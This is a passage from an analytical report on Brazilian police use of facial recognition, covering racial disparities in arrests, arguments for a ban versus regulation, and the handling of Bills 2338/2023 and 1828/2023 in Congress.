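| Prisoners in Brazil in 2019 | 66.7% |
| Residents of Rio state | 51% |

A high Black share among people arrested through facial recognition does not by itself point to a fault in the software. The second and third rows show that Brazilian policing and justice produce very high Black shares without an algorithm. Rio's police killed 1,814 people in 2019, and 86 per cent of them were Black, while about half of the state's residents are Black. Public defenders found at least 90 people wrongly jailed after photographic recognition, and 81 per cent of those whose race they knew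 were Black.

The share of Black people among those arrested would be best compared with their share of the watchlist. The cameras are mainly used to find people with open warrants, so if 90 per cent of the wanted people who passed them were Black, roughly 90 per cent of those arrested would be Black even if the system were perfectly accurate. Nobody appears to have published the racial make-up of these lists. Earlier police decisions probably influence who is on them, because police are up to four times as likely to stop Black people as white people, according to a study Miguel cites by the Instituto de Defesa do Direito de Defesa, a legal defence organisation.

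### What the figure supports

Nunes told Brasil de Fato that facial recognition speeds up a system that has long punished Black people more than white people. He did not present the share of Black people among those arrested as a measure of software error. The offences troubled him as much as that share did. Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo wrote in Brasil de Fato in 2019 that drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24 per cent of the arrests. Nunes said that most of the traffickers were small-time dealers. He had expected the police to use the technology against more serious crimes, such as homicide.

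This supports one part of Moreira's case, that the technology feeds the disproportionate imprisonment of Black Brazilians. It would do so even if every arrest were correct. A defender of the cameras could reply that a court has ordered each wanted person's arrest and that the police should carry out the order whatever the person's race. The disagreement is then about whether the warrants result from fair policing, which testing the software cannot settle.

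The share of Black people among those arrested is almost no evidence that the software errs more on Black faces. It mixes correct arrests with wrongful ones and omits most false matches, because police often release the person after checking a document. Hercog and Melo report that cameras at a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, in Bahia, captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests as a result. These are apparently the same alerts that Moreira attributes to Bahia as a whole. At least 870 of them would not appear in any count of arrests, and any racial gap in false matches would be mainly among those.

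Some kinds of racial bias would lower the Black share of arrests. For example, if the software more often failed to recognise wanted people with dark skin, police would arrest fewer of them. A lower percentage would therefore not prove that the system was fair.

Newer data on race are scarce. CESeC later raised its count for 2019 to 184 arrests, and again more than 90 per cent of those arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar. The outlet gives no racial breakdown for the 509 arrests that CESeC found between 2019 and 2022. São Paulo's figures are more recent and separate false matches from outdated warrants. But Vinícius Carvalho Lopacinski, in a 2025 master's dissertation that Miguel describes, argues that the public also needs to know the race of the people affected and where police stopped them. With these details for the 59 or so people taken to a station over facial recognition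 errors, researchers could begin to test whether false matches affect Black residents disproportionately. They would also need the same details for people whom officers released in the street, and the racial make-up of the people the cameras scanned.

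## Why does she hold that regulation short of a ban is not enough?

Better records could show whether false matches affect Black residents more, but they would not settle whether Brazil should ban facial recognition in policing or regulate it. The legal scholars Souza and Zanatta distinguish two arguments that critics often combine. Under the bias argument, the software should be repaired because it works worse for some groups. Under the oppression argument, it should be banned because it strengthens a state that already treats those groups unjustly, and repairing the software would not change that.

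Moreira bases her case for a ban on both the technology's current flaws and its role in oppression. Under the heading "Why ban?", her guide lists poor accuracy on *preto* and *pardo* faces, wrongful stops and high spending, and concludes that the technology is not worth it at its current stage of development. On its own, that reasoning supports a suspension until the software improves, which the campaign's open letter rejects. Negri and Winter, in *Falhas da regulamentação da inteligência artificial no combate à discriminação algorítmica*, similarly write that the technology is "still" incapable of use in criminal prosecution without demographic bias. A permanent ban needs the oppression argument, which Moreira makes in the guide when she warns against automating existing rights violations.

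### An accurate tool in an unequal penal system

Moreira argues that facial recognition would remain racist even with almost no errors. Her argument is strongest for the watchlist, because people are selected for it unequally and accurate software would only carry out that selection faster. Pablo Nunes of O Panóptico told Brasil de Fato that facial recognition is a new bet on incarceration, and that Brazil's growing prison population has not made the country safer.

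More diverse training data would not answer this objection, but defenders of the cameras can argue that a ban would leave unfair warrants in force while making it harder to find violent fugitives, whose victims may also be Black. Legislators could also restrict watchlists to people wanted for homicide, rape and similar crimes, which would address Nunes's complaint that the early arrests included so many small-time drug dealers. Moreira's premise therefore depends partly on a prediction that Brazilian authorities would not adopt such a restriction or keep to it.

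### Scanning everyone who passes

To find ten wanted people in a crowd, the police have to scan every face in it. Moreira told Brasil de Fato in December 2023 that most of the cameras, if not all, have no notice that they are running. People who don't know about a camera can hardly use the rights she explains in her Data Protection Day interview, such as seeing their data, correcting them and having them deleted.

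With enough cameras, the police can also reconstruct where someone went. Officers in Salvador told Davi, whom they stopped by mistake in 2021, that they had followed him through 15 metro stations. As examples of political use, the guide links to press reports about Indian police using facial recognition against Muslims and about fears of its use at protests in Moscow. The Brazilian example is a secret Justice Ministry dossier on anti-fascist teachers and police officers, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional. The dossier is evidence that Brazilian officials will make lists of opponents, though not that they have tracked opponents with cameras. The ruling suggests that the courts can restrain such abuse, at least after it comes to light.

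A law could reduce these risks by requiring signs, short watchlists and the immediate deletion of the numbers computed from every face that does not match. A live check would then leave no biometric record of an innocent person's movements. But the police could still search stored video later, so the law would have to restrict that too, and people in the street would have to trust the police to obey it.

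The campaign considers the scan itself a violation. In a submission to the Senate in May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies argued that scanning inhibits people from exercising their rights whether or not they are on a list. A defender could answer that passport officers and number-plate readers also check innocent people, and that few travellers feel accused by them. But people walking down a street are not crossing a border, and they cannot leave their faces at home as they can their cars. The two sides disagree about how much anonymity a person should have in public, and a lower error rate would not resolve that.

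### What outsiders can check

Moreira complains that the public cannot see how developers train the software, who sets the match threshold or which agencies share the images. Expresso Carioca asked the governments of Rio de Janeiro and Bahia for data on their systems and received no reply. The contracts can be obscure too. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a joint statement with the campaign and the coalition, describes newly opened companies in the state of Goiás that won contracts worth millions despite having no evident expertise. It adds that governments usually buy the technology without competitive bidding and often don't know how well it works.

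Regulation could resolve Moreira's objection to secrecy more easily than her other objections. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that researchers called for a specific national law, standard protocols that respect due process, regular independent audits and open contracts. The study it describes appears to be the 2025 survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders. If so, CESeC considers regulation urgent even though it signed the letter for a ban. The two positions are compatible, because someone who wants a ban may still prefer a regulated system to an unregulated one.

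Auditors can measure how often alerts are wrong only if the police keep a record of each stop. Human review works only if officers are willing to doubt the alert, and in São Paulo they held an 80-year-old Black man because the system matched him with a white man. These problems are reasons to write stricter rules, but they justify a ban only if Brazilian institutions will not enforce those rules. On that point, the campaign can point out that police have used the technology since 2014 without a regulatory framework.

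### The cost and the effect on crime

Moreira writes in the guide that manufacturers first donate equipment or lend it under cooperation agreements, and that these arrangements later become contracts worth millions. Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, according to the joint statement.

The figures for Bahia are less reliable. The guide puts the state's spending at R$665 million in 2021 alone, while the joint statement gives R$600 million for the whole period since 2019. These figures cannot both be right, although the larger one may be the value of a multi-year contract. In O Panóptico's comparison with health spending, the R$600 million would buy 1,500 ambulances at R$400,000 each, build 300 emergency care units at R$2 million each, or run a hospital for 32 years at almost R$19 million a year. Each item would use up the whole sum, so they are probably alternatives, but Moreira's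 wording suggests that the money would cover both the hospital and the ambulances.

Thallita Lima, who coordinates O Panóptico, told Expresso Carioca that facial recognition has no significant effect on crime, citing two of the project's studies. In Salvador, street robberies and attacks on life did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022. In Rio, crime rose during a 2019 pilot in Copacabana and at the Maracanã.

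As Lima describes them, both studies follow crime over time in places with cameras but don't compare them with similar places that had none, so they can't show what would have happened without the cameras. The Salvador period includes the pandemic, which changed how many people were on the streets, and it has no clear baseline because Bahia began introducing the system in 2019. The Rio pilot covered two busy areas, where crime can rise for many reasons. The studies are fair evidence against officials' promises of a visible fall in crime, but they cannot rule out a modest benefit. State governments could test for one by comparing neighbourhoods that received cameras at different times.

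The main evidence that facial recognition has a benefit is the number of arrests. Cândido reports more than 2,500 in Minas Gerais since 2025, about five times CESeC's incomplete count for all of Brazil between 2019 and 2022. The difference is large enough to make the guide's evidence of inefficiency, mostly from 2019, look out of date. But the Minas Gerais total doesn't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway, what they were wanted for, or what each arrest cost.

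High arrest totals strengthen Moreira's claim that facial recognition feeds mass imprisonment, but they weaken her claim that it is inefficient. The two claims are consistent only if "inefficient" means the cameras fail to make people safer. If it means they fail to find wanted people, Minas Gerais is a counterexample.

### The foreign precedents

Moreira told Brasil de Fato in 2023 that some countries had already banned facial recognition or were about to. Most of her examples support something weaker than the ban she wants.

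Her closest precedent is a June 2021 call by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor for a ban on automated recognition of people's features in publicly accessible spaces. That ban would have covered much more than policing. But the two bodies were advising on a draft law, and the legislators did not follow their advice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits live identification by police in public, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and for suspects in listed serious crimes.

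Moreira correctly describes the United Nations precedent as the High Commissioner for Human Rights' September 2021 call for a moratorium. The campaign's open letter rejects that remedy.

Moreira says a court in Buenos Aires found the city's system illegal and ordered the destruction of the data it had collected. The judges objected to how the city ran the system, including the lack of working oversight bodies. In 2023 an appeal court allowed the city to restart it once it met conditions including oversight and a check for discriminatory effects. The guide also links to a report that a court had ruled British police use of facial recognition unlawful. In that 2020 case, the judges found that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place cameras, which clearer rules could correct. Of these three examples, only the American one,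 from Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an outright ban, and it applies only to that city.

### Bill 2338/2023 and its four exceptions

Moreira does not appear to have commented publicly on Bill 2338/2023, the general AI bill, so the arguments about it here are the campaign's. The coalition behind the campaign supports regulating AI in general. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023), it calls regulation a fundamental way to prevent structural discrimination. It asks for a ban only on uses it considers too dangerous to regulate.

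In April 2024 the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, Eduardo Gomes, proposed to prohibit live biometric identification at a distance in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions. The Senate kept all four, with small changes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* reproduces the approved text, which allows live identification for:

1. criminal investigations and prosecutions, if a judge authorises it in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor;
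2. searches for victims of crime and missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
3. catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
4. recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

In their May 2024 submission, the campaign and five other groups struck out all four exceptions. Their main reason was that live cameras would still scan the face of everyone in the area under any exception. A judge's order for a phone tap limits whose calls the police hear, while an exception for live cameras limits only whom the police may look for.

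The fourth exception matters most in practice, because finding people with open warrants is already the main use of the technology in Brazil. There are always open warrants, so the police could run the cameras every day. The exception also sets no minimum level of seriousness, so as worded it would seem to cover even warrants for unpaid child support, for which Brazilian law allows imprisonment. The European exception for suspects is much narrower. A defender of the Brazilian exception could point out that a judge has approved each warrant, but that judge ordered the arrest of one person and did not consider whether to scan everyone at a railway station.

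The senators added safeguards that require any use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, respect due process and protect people from discrimination. A public official must also review the software's result. The coalition says the exceptions are in a "normative limbo" because the senators gave them no risk level and no governance rules. That is slightly too strong, given the safeguards. But the article lacks details that Moreira asks about: a match threshold, a time limit for keeping images and a duty to publish errors.

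The coalition's own proposal, in the *Pílulas*, also has a gap. It would ban identification without exceptions, but only "in real time", so an investigator could still run the software on stored images. That kind of search put José Domingos Leitão in custody for three days.

A special Senate committee approved the bill without a roll call, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators who voted against it and shows that the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings on it between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

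In November 2025 the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called the senators' text "too restrictive" and said limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. The coalition and the campaign replied in the joint statement of 18 December that the exceptions already cover every current use in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. If they are right, Ribeiro's worry is misplaced, because the police could carry on much as before.

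The signatories also argued that the data protection law's principles, such as purpose and necessity, still apply despite its exemption for public security, and that the ANPD, the data protection authority, had taken this view since 2023. They called police use of the technology unconstitutional, but this time they did not expressly demand a ban. They asked for "control mechanisms and limitations", impact assessments, independent studies and public consultation. This was probably a tactical choice, made when the rapporteur wanted to loosen the text, but it suggests that the campaign considers some regulation better than none.

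The Chamber had still not voted on the bill in late May 2026. The bill was then expected to return to the agenda with a companion government bill that would create a national system of AI governance (Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2026). If the deputies amend the Senate's text, it must go back to the senators.

### The camera bill

A separate bill on facial recognition cameras, Deputy Rodrigo Gambale's Bill 1828/2023, has since moved faster. It originally authorised the cameras in railway and bus stations, train carriages, streets and public offices throughout Brazil. The Chamber's public security committee backed it with a substitute text, according to an agenda from Câmara dos Deputados (2026).

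By July 2026 a new rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., had added limits. *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2026) describes a draft that still permits the cameras in those places but prohibits mass surveillance and provides for human intervention, transparency and data security. Police searching for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, and the search would be time-limited and open to audit. Public bodies could also sign agreements with transport companies to connect their systems.

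Supporters of the draft bill evidently believe that police can scan faces in streets and stations without conducting mass surveillance, while the campaign holds that scanning everyone in a public place is mass surveillance by definition. If the bill becomes law, it could give police the federal legal basis that Moreira said in 2023 was missing, and the campaign would then have to rely on its other arguments.

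The Chamber then passed a version of the bill. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) describes it as setting general rules for public bodies and operators of essential public services. The Senate registered the bill on 1 September 2026, when it was waiting for referral.
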